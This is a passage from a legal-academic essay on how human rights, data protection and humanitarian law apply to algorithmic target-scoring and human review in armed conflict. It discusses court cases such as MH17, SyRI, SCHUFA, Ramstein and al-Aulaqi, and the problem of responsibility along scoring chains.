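The AI Act is the best evidence for this reading. In its first draft, in April 2021, the European Commission justified the military exclusion by citing the EU's common foreign and security policy, which has its own treaty rules. Later that year Slovenia, then chairing negotiations among the member states, proposed a different reason. ECNL (2022), a group that works on law for non-profit organisations, records that the new text called public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI used with lethal force. The final recital kept that reason and added a reference to Article 4(2). Legislators therefore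 did consider lethal force, and they excluded private manufacturers whom they could probably have regulated.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is weaker evidence. Its exclusion of defence repeats a limit in the organisation's 1949 founding statute and so looks like a matter of legal powers, but the statute cannot have required a complete exclusion, because Convention 108+, which the organisation adopted six years earlier, covers defence. The states negotiating the AI convention evidently wanted a complete exclusion, but nothing in the text indicates that they had rejected human review as unsuitable for war.

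The opposing reading is much stronger for the GDPR, whose exclusion for activities "outside the scope of Union law" marks where the EU's power ends. The exclusion would be worded the same way even if every member state thought that soldiers needed stricter rules on automated decisions than banks do. Britain, the Netherlands and Germany could decide the question for themselves, and all three started by including their armed forces.

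Those national laws support the conclusion that an army can follow data protection law as its ordinary rule and justify exceptions when it fights. They do not show that the three parliaments considered Article 22 suitable for combat, because the British exemption extends to the rules on automated decisions and the Dutch minister can disapply the whole scheme when targeting begins. A government that wanted to keep human review during a deployment could leave that part of the law in force.

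The AI Act's recital leaves the question of whether token approval is acceptable in war to international law, which could adopt the same rule as civilian law. The exclusion is therefore only as reassuring as the international rules it relies on, and the clause on human review was reportedly dropped during the Geneva talks.

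## Whether human rights law governs automated decisions during armed conflict

Unlike most data protection and AI statutes, the main human rights treaties have no exclusion for armed forces. To challenge a strike that an officer approved without reading the system's recommendation, a claimant relying on these treaties has to establish three things: that human rights law applies in war, that it protects people outside the attacking state's territory, and that it limits how the state may reach its decision. A government that accepts that human rights law applies in war can still defeat the claim by showing that the law does not protect people outside its territory.

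### Killing under two bodies of law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Israel and the United States have both ratified, forbids states to deprive anyone of life "arbitrarily". Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights is stricter, permitting lethal force only when absolutely necessary to defend someone from violence, make a lawful arrest, prevent an escape, or put down a riot. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers in their barracks is doing none of these things, but the attack is normally lawful under international humanitarian law (IHL). Schabas contrasts the high rank of the right to life in international law with IHL's tolerance of killing in armed conflict.

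Lawyers often deal with the clash through lex specialis, the principle that the more specific rule prevails. In the strong version, IHL displaces human rights law during hostilities. In the weak version, human rights law still applies, and lawyers use IHL to interpret its vague words, such as "arbitrarily". The two versions often lead to the same conclusion about a killing, but they differ where IHL has no specific rule, as with giving every resident of a territory a score. Residents can still rely on the right to privacy under the weak version, but they have no human rights claim about the scoring under the strong one.

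The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, used the weak version in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It said that the right to life continues in war, but that the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing is arbitrary. In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in the West Bank, it said that some rights may fall only under IHL, some only under human rights law, and some under both. In 2005, in a case about Uganda's military activities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it did not mention lex specialis and said only that both bodies of law had to be considered. The European Court of Human Rights noted this change in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) and added that it had never applied the term lex specialis to the European Convention. It uses IHL to interpret the Convention, but held that IHL never excludes the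 Convention completely.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, takes a similar view in General Comment 36, its guidance on the right to life. The comment dates from 30 October 2018, according to Opinio Juris' *The Human Rights Committee’s General Comment No. 36* (2019). It says that lethal force consistent with IHL is "in general, not arbitrary", but that failing to take precautions, and so putting civilians' lives at risk, also violates the Covenant. It also says that states should generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks and how they identify targets, so an army that refused to say whether its analysts open the files would not be following that guidance.

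The Committee also discusses autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment". It says states should not develop and use them without first establishing that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. This puts the burden of proof on the state but does not ban the weapons. The passage does not cover software that recommends targets to a person. However, states must consider how any means or method of warfare they adopt affects the right to life, and the Committee could apply this duty to targeting software. Its general comments influence courts but do not bind states.

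The United States and Israel reject much of this. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* treats IHL as the controlling law on the conduct of hostilities. The US government accepts that war does not automatically suspend the Covenant, but it reads the Covenant as protecting only people who are both on American territory and under American jurisdiction. That reading would exclude a man in Yemen whether or not IHL takes precedence as lex specialis. Israel has told the Committee that the two bodies of law may converge in some respects but remain distinct and apply in different circumstances. It also denies that the Covenant applies in the West Bank and Gaza.

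The ICJ rejected Israel's territorial argument in 2004. Israel's Supreme Court also leaves more room for human rights law than the government does. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killing, the court treated IHL as lex specialis but held that human rights law can fill gaps in it. A lawyer could argue that scoring a whole population falls into such a gap.

### Attacks on people outside a state's control

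Under Article 1 of the European Convention, a state owes rights to everyone within its "jurisdiction", which here means having enough control over a person or a place. An army that occupies a town clearly has such control, but this is harder to say of a missile crew that hits people 100 kilometres away. In *Banković* (2001), the European court refused to hear a case about a NATO air strike in Yugoslavia, because a state does not acquire jurisdiction over people merely by harming them.

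*Hassan v. United Kingdom* (2014) concerned an Iraqi whom British troops captured in 2003. The court held that he came within British jurisdiction once he was in custody. It also accepted that the army could detain prisoners of war, although the Convention doesn't list this as a permitted reason for detention and Britain had not used its right to suspend part of the Convention in an emergency. The ruling made the Convention easier to apply in war, but it didn't help people whom an army attacks without capturing.

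In *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, in January 2021, the court largely ruled out that possibility for the five-day war of August 2008. It held that when armies fight for control of an area "in a context of chaos", neither controls the area or the individuals in it. The Convention therefore did not protect a family from Russian shelling, although a prisoner could still have Convention rights against Russia.

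Later that year, in *Carter v. Russia*, the court held that the killing of Alexander Litvinenko, a Russian defector whom agents poisoned in London, fell within Russia's jurisdiction. The agents had physical power over his life in what the court called "proximate targeting".

The invasion of Ukraine led the court to reconsider whether a state has jurisdiction over people it attacks from a distance. France and Britain, intervening in the case, wanted to limit jurisdiction to territory under a state's effective control and people in its physical custody. Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, reports that Britain warned a broader rule would expose battlefield decisions to unbounded scrutiny. On 9 July 2025 the Grand Chamber, the court's most senior panel, nevertheless held that Russia had jurisdiction over people affected by its military attacks across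 Ukraine from 2014 until 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention. This included people in areas that Russian forces did not control.

The European Court of Human Rights gave two main reasons. The attacks were extensive and strategically planned, which was "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". Russia also carried them out to take and keep Ukrainian territory, and in doing so assumed some responsibility for the people they affected.

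Khachatryan concludes that launching sustained, organised attacks is now enough to bring the victims within the Convention. JURIST's *Dismantling the Chaos Exception* (2025) also emphasises the distinction between planned attacks and unplanned violence. Neither gives much weight to Russia's aim of taking territory, which the court included in its conclusion as well as its account of the facts.

A ruling three months later suggests that planning a single strike is not enough. On 12 August 2008, a few hours before the ceasefire in Georgia, a missile hit the town of Gori and killed Stan Storimans, a Dutch journalist. Dutch investigators identified it as an Iskander, a type that only Russia had, and found that Georgian forces had already left the town. The Dutch government argued that there had been no chaos at either the launch site or the point of impact. In *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v.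 Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights still held that the killing fell outside Russia's jurisdiction. It had already ruled on that phase of the 2008 war, and its findings about Ukraine concerned a different conflict. (Russia's separate duty to investigate the death did apply, and Russia had breached it.)

Since 2025, active fighting no longer always excludes jurisdiction, and a state can have jurisdiction over people it attacks in territory it does not control. But the court reached that result by examining a whole campaign of conquest, and it did not overrule *Banković* or *Georgia v. Russia (II)*.

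Suppose a European air force selects a man abroad because of his score, watches him for three weeks and bombs his house, without seeking to hold territory. The strike is not chaotic. His family could cite *Carter* because the state singled him out, but a drone several kilometres overhead is not obviously "proximate". The air force could cite *Banković* and currently seems to have the better argument, though a court willing to extend the Ukrainian judgment could still decide for the family.

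The UN Human Rights Committee would have less difficulty finding that human rights law applies. General Comment 36 covers people outside a state's control if the state's military activities affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner", and the death of someone on a target list is highly foreseeable.

### "Friend" and "foe" over eastern Ukraine

Part of the Ukrainian judgment concerns Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a Buk anti-aircraft missile shot down on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. That part may be the closest the court has come to ruling on machine identification in war.

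A full Buk system has eleven vehicles, including a command post and a separate radar for finding targets. The launcher can operate alone with its own radar, but that radar identifies only its own side's military aircraft as "friend" and labels all other aircraft, including airliners, "foe". Russia had supplied a single launcher to eastern Ukraine, where civilian aircraft were still flying at high altitude.

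The court accepted that the crew had fired deliberately, most likely believing that the target was a military aircraft. A human had therefore decided to attack, but that did not make the attack lawful. Russia provided no information about what anyone had done to check the identification, and the court inferred that nobody had taken any other measures to verify the target. It held that the launch breached the IHL rules on distinction and precautions and violated the right to life.

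Russia had also broken a second duty, to protect people from a risk it knew or ought to have known about. For instance, it could have involved air traffic controllers or warned airlines. This duty would matter for targeting software because it applies before any particular nomination. If an army knew from testing that a program often marked civil defence workers as militants, a court could ask why the army had deployed it without a safeguard against that mistake.

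Judges may treat an honest mistake differently. The European Court of Human Rights left open whether an honest and reasonable mistake would excuse an attack, because Russia had not shown that one had occurred, but it called feasible verification "an important consideration". The Human Rights Law Centre, which intervened in the case, argued that there should be no violation if the people in charge took every feasible step to verify the target. Khachatryan mistakenly presents this argument as the court's own test.

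By the same reasoning, if an army refused to produce its logs of what analysts opened, a court could infer that the analysts had checked very little. The analogy is limited because the launcher's radar could not distinguish an airliner from an enemy bomber, whereas a scoring program may be right most of the time. A state that took part in the proceedings could also describe its precautions. The court would then have to decide how much checking a fairly accurate program needs, and the MH17 ruling gives little guidance on that.

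### A fraud score and the right to private life

The Covenant and the European Convention have no article on automated decisions, so a claimant has to rely on a more general right. In the Netherlands, civil society groups used the right to private life, in Article 8 of the Convention, to challenge SyRI (System Risk Indication), a system the government used to look for tax and social benefit fraud. SyRI linked up to 17 categories of data from several public bodies and produced a risk report on anyone who seemed to merit investigation.

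The state said SyRI merely compared existing records with a simple decision tree, but it would not disclose the risk model because people could then adjust their behaviour. The Hague District Court (2020) said it therefore could not assess whether the state's description was correct. A court would face much the same problem with the Israeli military's description of Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

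A risk report did not always lead to an investigation, and officials could not use it as the sole basis for enforcement. The court held that a report still had a significant effect on the private life of the person it concerned. The authorities could keep a report for two years, the police and prosecutors could learn of it on request, and nobody had to tell the person that it existed.

The claimants also argued that SyRI breached Article 22 of the GDPR, since merely removing false positives was not meaningful human intervention. The court declined to decide this as unnecessary, because it found that the law authorising SyRI failed to strike a fair balance between its aims and people's privacy. According to the court's summary, Rechtspraak's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", and the law therefore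 had no binding effect.

The court ruled against SyRI without deciding how carefully officials reviewed its reports. Someone who challenged targeting software on the same grounds would not have to prove that a nomination was a solely automated decision, or even that it led to a strike. The IDF's rule that its tools are never the sole basis for a target would not defeat the claim, since SyRI had a similar rule.

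A defence ministry would have stronger arguments than the Dutch welfare authorities had in SyRI. Article 8 allows necessary interference with privacy for national security, and a state can derogate from it in wartime. Finding fighters is a more important aim than finding benefit fraud, and an enemy who learned the indicators could exploit them to kill people. SyRI is also a first-instance judgment about peacetime administration. Even so, the need to keep a model from the enemy would not explain withholding it from judges in a closed hearing.

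### Privacy and the need to verify

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argue that developing and using AI-based autonomous weapons would probably require mass surveillance. They consider such surveillance always an arbitrary interference with privacy, because it is neither necessary nor proportionate. Their claim that it can never be necessary seems too broad for a war in which fighters live among civilians. The proportionality objection is stronger, since most people whose records an army collects will have nothing to do with the fighting.

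UN bodies have also begun to examine military technology beyond weapons. A draft resolution of the UN Human Rights Council (2022) asked the Council's Advisory Committee to study the human rights implications of new technologies in the military domain. According to Third World Network, a February 2025 draft of the study said that the life cycle of these technologies presents "unique challenges" for human rights. The Advisory Committee's later report says that such technologies are not always weapons, so its scope is wide enough to include decision-support software, which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons largely leave out.

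In their submission to the study, *Protecting Human Rights from Military Technologies* (Digital Rights Alliance, 2023), national human rights institutions from 24 countries call an "informed human in the loop" a principal safeguard against discrimination. They want that person to be trained in the flaws of data and algorithms and encouraged to scrutinise the output. They add that this safeguard is insufficient on its own and that states should consider whether to automate the function at all. The training and scrutiny they describe are close to what European regulators require of a reviewer, but the submission mainly concerns autonomous weapons and has no legal force.

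Scholars have developed the privacy argument further in *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Times of Armed Conflict* (2022), edited by Russell Buchan and Asaf Lubin. Lubin argues that both rights still apply in war and should constrain how armies collect and analyse data, including with AI. Omar Yousef Shehabi's chapter deals with occupation, where an army governs a population as well as fighting and so has unusual opportunities to gather data on it. Tal Mimran and Yuval Shany say states should consider privacy when they develop and introduce new military technologies. Their approach could influence the design of a targeting program before anyone appears on its list, whereas a lawsuit after a strike would come too late to do so.

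However, privacy can conflict with careful review. To find out whether a man belongs to an armed group, an analyst may need to read his messages and learn whom he meets. A strict limit on such data could leave the analyst with a score and little else. The privacy argument is therefore more convincing against the first sweep of everyone's phone records than against a close examination of someone whom other evidence already implicates, because that examination may save his life.

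### An unread approval in court

Suppose a European army occupies a town abroad and scores its residents. An officer approves a shopkeeper's nomination without reading it, and soldiers kill him in his home. The occupying state has jurisdiction, so the shopkeeper had all the Convention rights. If there is no fighting in the town, a court would probably treat the operation as policing and ask whether the killing was absolutely necessary, including whether the soldiers could have arrested him. A high score would not show that the killing was necessary or that arrest was impossible. The court also examines how officials planned an operation, so it could fault the officer's approval as well as the shooting. Other residents could bring a privacy claim about the scoring, although no court has yet applied the SyRI reasoning to an occupation.

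Suppose the same nomination leads to an air strike during active hostilities. If the strike belongs to a planned campaign to seize territory, a court could follow the Ukrainian judgment and find jurisdiction. It could then hold that the officer who approved the nomination without reading it had not done everything feasible to verify it. If the shopkeeper was a civilian, that failure would support a finding that the state had violated his right to life. The state could answer that there was no time to check, but it would need evidence. If the strike was an isolated counterterrorism operation, the case might fail on jurisdiction before the court considered the officer's approval.

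If the shopkeeper really was a fighter, his family would probably lose a right-to-life claim, however careless the officer had been. Under General Comment 36, killing him in accordance with IHL would generally not be arbitrary. The European court has not yet decided how such a killing fits Article 2, whose short list of permitted purposes does not include it. States can derogate from Article 2 for "lawful acts of war", but according to the Human Rights Law Centre no state ever has. By contrast, a bank that unlawfully automates a loan refusal breaches Article 22 of the GDPR even if the applicant would never have repaid the loan.

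If the army were Israeli or American, neither hypothetical case could go to the European court, because Israel and the United States are not parties to the Convention. They also have not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. The ICJ can give an advisory opinion if a UN body asks for one. In 2024 it gave one advising that Israel still had obligations in Gaza in proportion to its degree of control there. These opinions are not binding, and a family seeking a binding judgment would normally have to persuade the attacking state's own courts.

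## Who makes the decision when one body scores and another acts

Before the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency could refuse to explain a score on the grounds that it had only prepared data for someone else's decision. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that defence in 2014, according to CIPL's *Decoding Responsibility in the Era of Automated Decisions* (2024). The lender could not explain the score either, because it did not know the formula. The ruling closed that gap by treating the score itself as the decision.

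After a mistaken strike, a family could be told that the commander cannot explain a score somebody else produced, and that whoever produced it did not order the attack. This could happen when a company supplies an army with software, when an intelligence unit passes names to a commander, or when one state passes data or names to another.

### Finding the decision in a long chain

Two years before the SCHUFA judgment, *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examined multi-stage profiling, in which several steps, some automated and some manual, lead to an outcome. Binns and Veale identified five difficulties in applying Article 22 to such profiling, and Mireille Hildebrandt sets these out in a review for Jotwell.

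People may review most cases properly while software alone settles the rest. If analysts study 900 of 1,000 nominations and a tired night shift passes the other 100 unread, the unit's average looks respectable, but nobody made a decision about those 100 people. It can also be unclear which step counts as the decision, and whether a step must have harmed someone to count or only have been capable of it. A nomination that no commander acts on might count only under the second reading. Automated steps can rule out some outcomes before a person gets involved, and concentrating on the last step draws attention away from everything before it.

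Early filtering in recruitment harms the applicants whom the software drops, because the recruiter never sees them and they lose their chance of a job. In targeting, the people dropped are safer, but the analyst may lose evidence about those who remain. Suppose a program picks out 20 of a man's 3,000 messages because they resemble a militant's. The analyst can read all 20 carefully and never see the other 2,980, which show that he runs a bakery.

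Binns and Veale doubted that courts could extract clear and consistent rules for many realistic decision chains. SCHUFA involved a very short chain. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, expects the ruling's "determining role" test to be harder to apply where officials keep some discretion. Palmiotto studied software in migration and asylum cases, where a human nearly always makes the final decision on a refusal, and classified the software by what officials use it for.

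Automated triage sorts cases, for instance by sending complicated applications to experienced staff. The British Home Office said that it used a visa tool, which took account of nationality, only to allocate applications, not to decide them. It agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020 after campaigners went to court. Automated suspicion picks out people for investigation. Another Home Office system flags possible sham marriages. Officials may then interview the couple, visit their home or delay the wedding for up to 70 days. Automated evidence helps prove a fact. Canadian officials revoked two Somali sisters' refugee status mainly because facial recognition software had matched their photographs to those of Kenyan citizens. A court later found the decision unreasonable.

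Palmiotto thinks none of these uses normally counts as a solely automated decision, though all of them can violate people's rights. That conclusion may be too hasty for automated suspicion. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the Hague court agreed that submitting a SyRI risk report had a significant effect under Article 22, though not a legal effect. A flag can therefore meet the article's condition about effects before any official acts on it.

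Palmiotto's classes are useful for targeting because one score can serve all three purposes. A high score puts a man at the top of an analyst's queue, gives the analyst a reason to investigate him, and then goes into his file as proof that he belongs to an armed group. The analyst has then counted the score twice, as the reason for investigating and as part of the findings. A unit could avoid this by requiring analysts to justify an identification without citing the score that prompted it.

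Mike argues that many small automated steps can add up to one decision under Article 22, even if none would count as a decision alone. He distinguishes a single missed opportunity from a judgment that changes a person's standing. A ride that Uber offers to another driver is only a missed opportunity. Deliveroo's ranking of couriers changed their standing because it controlled their access to the busiest shifts. Mike developed this doctrine himself from national decisions, and the boundary is less settled than he suggests, since the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also counted ride assignment as an automated decision.

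A nomination changes a person's standing and may change other people's. If a program scores people partly on their contact with known militants, marking one man raises the scores of his brother and his colleagues. No analyst decided to move the brother closer to the cut-off, and an analyst who later clears the first man may not realise that the brother's score needs correcting. Mike's theory explains why such a process deserves scrutiny as a whole, but it does not identify who must answer for it. If five organisations each ran one step, each could say that the decision was made by the whole chain and not at its own step.

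### The suppliers' objection

CIPL, a think tank funded by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth and more than 85 companies, objects that the SCHUFA judgment makes suppliers responsible for what their customers do. Credit agencies built their business on the understanding that the lender decides and bears the responsibility. Financial regulators insist on this too, because they do not let a bank outsource its legal duties. Agencies typically instruct lenders in their contracts to consider factors besides the score. Some lenders set the risk parameters themselves or buy scores from several agencies. CIPL would therefore confine the judgment to credit scoring cases with similar facts.

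It is true that an agency cannot control how a bank's clerks use its scores. The argument from the contracts is less persuasive, because CIPL itself says that lenders quite commonly refuse people at first on a low score alone. An agency that knows this can hardly assume that lenders follow the clause in its contract.

The point about risk parameters is stronger and applies well to armies. If an army lowers the cut-off from 90 to 80, the company that wrote the program did not choose to accept the extra mistakes. But the company may be the only one that knows the program confuses militants with ambulance crews. A sensible rule would make each body answer for what it knows and controls, so both would have duties.

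### Three ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who knows how the score works | Who can stop the attack | Who bears legal duties now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and armed force | The company knows the model; the force knows its own data and cut-off | The force; the company can only withdraw its product | The state under IHL; the company mainly under contracts, export controls and criminal law |
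| Intelligence unit and strike commander | The unit, if it runs or can examine the software | The commander; the unit can withdraw a nomination | The state for both; individuals for their own crimes |
| Supporting state and attacking state | The supporting state if it supplies scores; the attacking state if it receives only raw data | The attacking state; the supporting state can stop helping | The attacking state for the attack; the supporting state for knowing assistance and under its own constitution |

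International humanitarian law does not require a software company to verify targets, and withdrawing a product is an imprecise way to prevent a mistake. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry after press reports that the military was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls. A supplier can withdraw services over a period of weeks, but it usually cannot stop a strike planned for the same night.

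American law offers a more precise model. Under a defence that the Supreme Court recognised in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor can escape liability for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The warning condition places the duty to disclose a danger on the party that knows about it. Applied to targeting software, it would give a company a reason to tell the army which groups its program tends to misidentify, although the army would still decide whether to use the program.

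The division between intelligence staff and commanders caused a serious mistake long before anyone used machine learning for targeting. On 7 May 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the building as a target, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. An officer had worked out the address wrongly, and the databases that reviewers consulted still listed the embassy at its old location. The strike's planners treated the identification as settled. A modern commander who receives a name and a score of 92 is in a similar position, with even less chance of seeing how the unit arrived at the score.

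The state's responsibility does not depend on which agency was careless, because international law attributes the conduct of both the intelligence service and the air force to the state. The First Additional Protocol's duty to verify binds the people who plan an attack as well as those who order it, so it could well cover an intelligence unit that prepares a target. Inside the state, responsibility can disappear much more easily, because each organisation can treat the mistake as the other's.

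### Helping another state to attack

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rule on assistance in Article 16 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful if it had committed the act itself. The International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law in 2007. Lawyers still disagree about whether the assisting state must also intend to help with the wrongful act.

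Suppose a state gives its ally 1,000 names and knows from testing that about 100 are wrong, but not which ones. That alone would probably not make the state responsible under Article 16, since a mistaken attack is not unlawful if the attacker did everything feasible to verify the target. The case for responsibility is much stronger if the state also knows that its ally attacks without checking the names, though a court that required intent might still find this insufficient.

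Under Article 16, the supporting state is responsible only if the attacking state acts wrongfully, whereas SCHUFA can breach Article 22 by producing a score even if the lender does nothing unlawful.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has considered what a supporting state owes under its own constitution. The United States uses a satellite relay station at its Ramstein air base in Germany to control armed drones abroad. It told the German defence ministry about the station in 2010 and 2011, and Germany did not object. According to *No responsibility, no consequences*, published by ECCHR, the human rights group that supported the claimants, the United States cannot control its drones over Yemen in real time without data relayed through Ramstein.

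In August 2012 an American drone strike killed relatives of the bin Ali Jaber family in Yemen. The family sued Germany in 2014. According to the German appeal judgment in ICRC's *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*, an American court rejected a separate claim against the United States in February 2016 as a political question, without examining whether the strike was lawful. In March 2019 an appeal court in Münster ordered the German government to take steps to ensure that US use of the Ramstein air base for strikes in Yemen complied with international law. GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021) records that the court found important "factual indications" that some past strikes had been unlawful. The Federal Administrative Court reversed the order in 2020, holding that Germany's diplomatic efforts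 were enough.

The Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint on 15 July 2025 but laid down a rule that could help later claimants. As Frau and Brunner (2026) explain in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, Germany has a general mandate to protect fundamental human rights and the core rules of IHL, even abroad. Individuals can rely on this mandate only once it becomes a concrete duty. That requires both a sufficient connection with German state authority, through a specific contribution of some weight, and a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate rules that protect life. The victims need not be German or live in Germany.

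Frau and Brunner read the judgment as finding a sufficient connection, because the relay station played a central role and the United States had built it there for the purpose. osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reports instead that the court left Germany's constitutional responsibility open. The family lost in any case because the court saw no serious danger of systematic violations. It gave weight to the German government's view of the law as long as that view was tenable, and it considered the American criteria for choosing targets an acceptable interpretation. ECCHR said that legal protection for individuals remained "a theoretical possibility without practical consequences", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025).

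A state that supplied nominations would be more closely connected to the strikes than one that hosted a relay station, because it would be helping to choose who dies. Systematic violations would still be hard to prove. Faulty software repeats its mistakes, so an audit might reveal a pattern that individual strikes would not. But the claimants would need to see that audit, and they would also have to show that the ally was breaking the law and not merely making mistakes.

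The court's next case suggests that such evidence will be hard to obtain. In February 2026 it declined to hear a complaint about German licences for arms exports to Israel, relying on its reasoning in the Ramstein case. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion without limits* calls this a missed chance to test the new duty. It objects that the government grants licences behind closed doors and later publishes information too abstract to review properly. An ally's targeting data would be even more secret than these licensing decisions.

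### Keeping the commander responsible

If the law treats an intelligence unit's nomination of a target as the decision, the commander who orders the strike could use the excuse of having merely carried it out. SCHUFA has not given banks that excuse. The CJEU did not hold that the lender made no decision, and in 2025 the Austrian regulator treated a credit agency's score and an energy supplier's rejection as two separate decisions. A military rule could separate the decisions in the same way, holding the unit responsible for the identification and the commander responsible for the attack, including the choice to rely on that identification.

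Even when both bodies are responsible, each may do less because the other exists. Suppose a list of 100 names contains ten mistakes. A single reviewer who catches half of them leaves five. If two reviewers check the list in turn, and each catches only a fifth of the mistakes that reach them because they assume the other is being careful, about six remain, so the list is slightly worse than it would be with one careful reviewer.

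The GDPR partly answers this question in its rules on joint controllers, which are bodies that decide together why and how to process someone's data. They must agree how to divide their duties, but the data subject can exercise rights against either, whatever their agreement says. If both are responsible for the same damage, either can be required to pay for all of it and then recover the other's share.

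An army could apply the idea without giving anyone on its target list a right to sue. The nominating body would have to send the evidence with each name, say how old the evidence is, and disclose any group the software tends to misidentify. The commander would need the power to question a nomination and send it back, and would have to report mistakes discovered after a strike, since the people who maintain the software may otherwise never hear of them. An independent investigator could then find both the nominating body and the commander at fault for the same death.

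Allies often refuse to reveal how they obtained intelligence, sometimes to protect an informant's life. In that case the commander should have to verify the target from sources that do not depend on the ally's score, or call off the strike if that is impossible. This would take time, and an army that depends heavily on an ally's intelligence would lose some targets. The ally would also have a duty to stop supplying names once it learned that nobody was checking them.

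## What a person marked as a target could contest

A commander can question the nomination of a target, but the man nominated knows things that nobody in the chain of command does. He may know that the phone belongs to his brother, or that his own calls to a militant are about money the militant owes him. Civilian law lets people supply such facts and have a decision reconsidered, which lawyers call contestation.

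Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the decision. These rights can correct mistakes. They also establish that the institution owes the person an answer, and they require officials to defend what they did. A substitute may serve one of these purposes but not the others.

### A phone contract for ten euros

People can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her uncreditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, and said the rest was a trade secret.

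An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had complied, although the agency had sent CK nothing more. A second court then asked an expert what CK needed. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula and the value she had received for each factor, as well as other people's scores from the surrounding year, so that CK could check the agency's account.

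The CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a form the customer can follow, so neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough. It may be sufficient to say how far different data would have changed the result. The court tied this duty to Article 22(3), because people who don't know the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it (paragraphs 55 and 56).

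A company that claims secrecy must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Mike warns that selective disclosure may still leave people unable to look for bias or error. But an outsider at least examines what the company wants to hide. That would have helped CK, because the explanation she was given contradicted the result that had lost her the contract.

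A targeting unit could explain that a man's score would have been 61 instead of 92 without four calls to a certain number. An analyst could check those calls. The man might be able to account for them if he saw the explanation, but a militant would also learn from it which phone to stop using.

The law has ways to deal with three difficulties when they arise separately. If the evidence is secret, a judge can read it in private. If a warning would defeat the purpose, as with freezing a bank account, the hearing can come afterwards. If the harm is irreversible, as with an execution, the hearing comes first and the defendant sees the evidence. A person on a target list faces all three at once. The army cannot warn him, so he gets no hearing before the attack, and he cannot have one afterwards because the attack will probably kill him.

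### The American lawsuits

In August 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi sued to stop the US government from killing his son Anwar, an American-Yemeni cleric in hiding in Yemen. The press had reported that Anwar was on the kill lists of the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command. His father asked the court to forbid the killing unless Anwar posed a concrete, specific and imminent threat that only lethal force could stop, and to make the government disclose its criteria.

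In December 2010, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, a father's suit to stop the government from killing his son Anwar. Bates first held that the father lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. A father can sue for an adult son only if the son cannot come to court himself and the case serves the son's interests. Bates found that Anwar could go peacefully to the American embassy or contact lawyers over the internet, and had shown no wish to use American courts. Bates also relied on the political question doctrine, under which judges leave some decisions to the elected branches. He saw no standard a court could use to assess the president's reading of military intelligence. He admitted that the conclusion was "somewhat unsettling", since the government needs a judge's approval to put a citizen abroad under electronic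 surveillance.

The suggestion about the embassy assumes that the person knows he is a target. Newspapers had reported Anwar's listing months earlier, but a man whom software nominated last night would not know he had a reason to go to an embassy.

An American drone killed Anwar on 30 September 2011, along with another US citizen, Samir Khan. Two weeks later a strike aimed at someone else killed Anwar's teenage son, Abdulrahman. The families sued several officials for damages in the same court and lost (*Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta*, 2014). According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Al-Aulaqi et al. v. Panetta et al*, Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected the due process claims for Khan and Abdulrahman because officials had not targeted them, and negligence does not violate due process. She found the claim for Anwar "plausible" but held that US law offered no remedy for it.

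SCOTUSblog reported that the Justice Department had refused to show Judge Collyer secret statements that Judge Bates had received in the earlier case, insisting that she rule on its legal objections first. She rebuked the department for this. An Austrian credit agency in a dispute about a phone contract would have had to give such material to the court.

Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist with Syrian and Pakistani citizenship, sued in 2017, arguing that he was on the kill list because SKYNET had labelled him a possible terrorist. SKYNET was an American system that analysed phone records and other metadata to pick out possible terrorists, and Zaidan's name appeared in material about it published online. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militant leaders, and a reporter who calls militants and travels to meet them could easily resemble one in such data.

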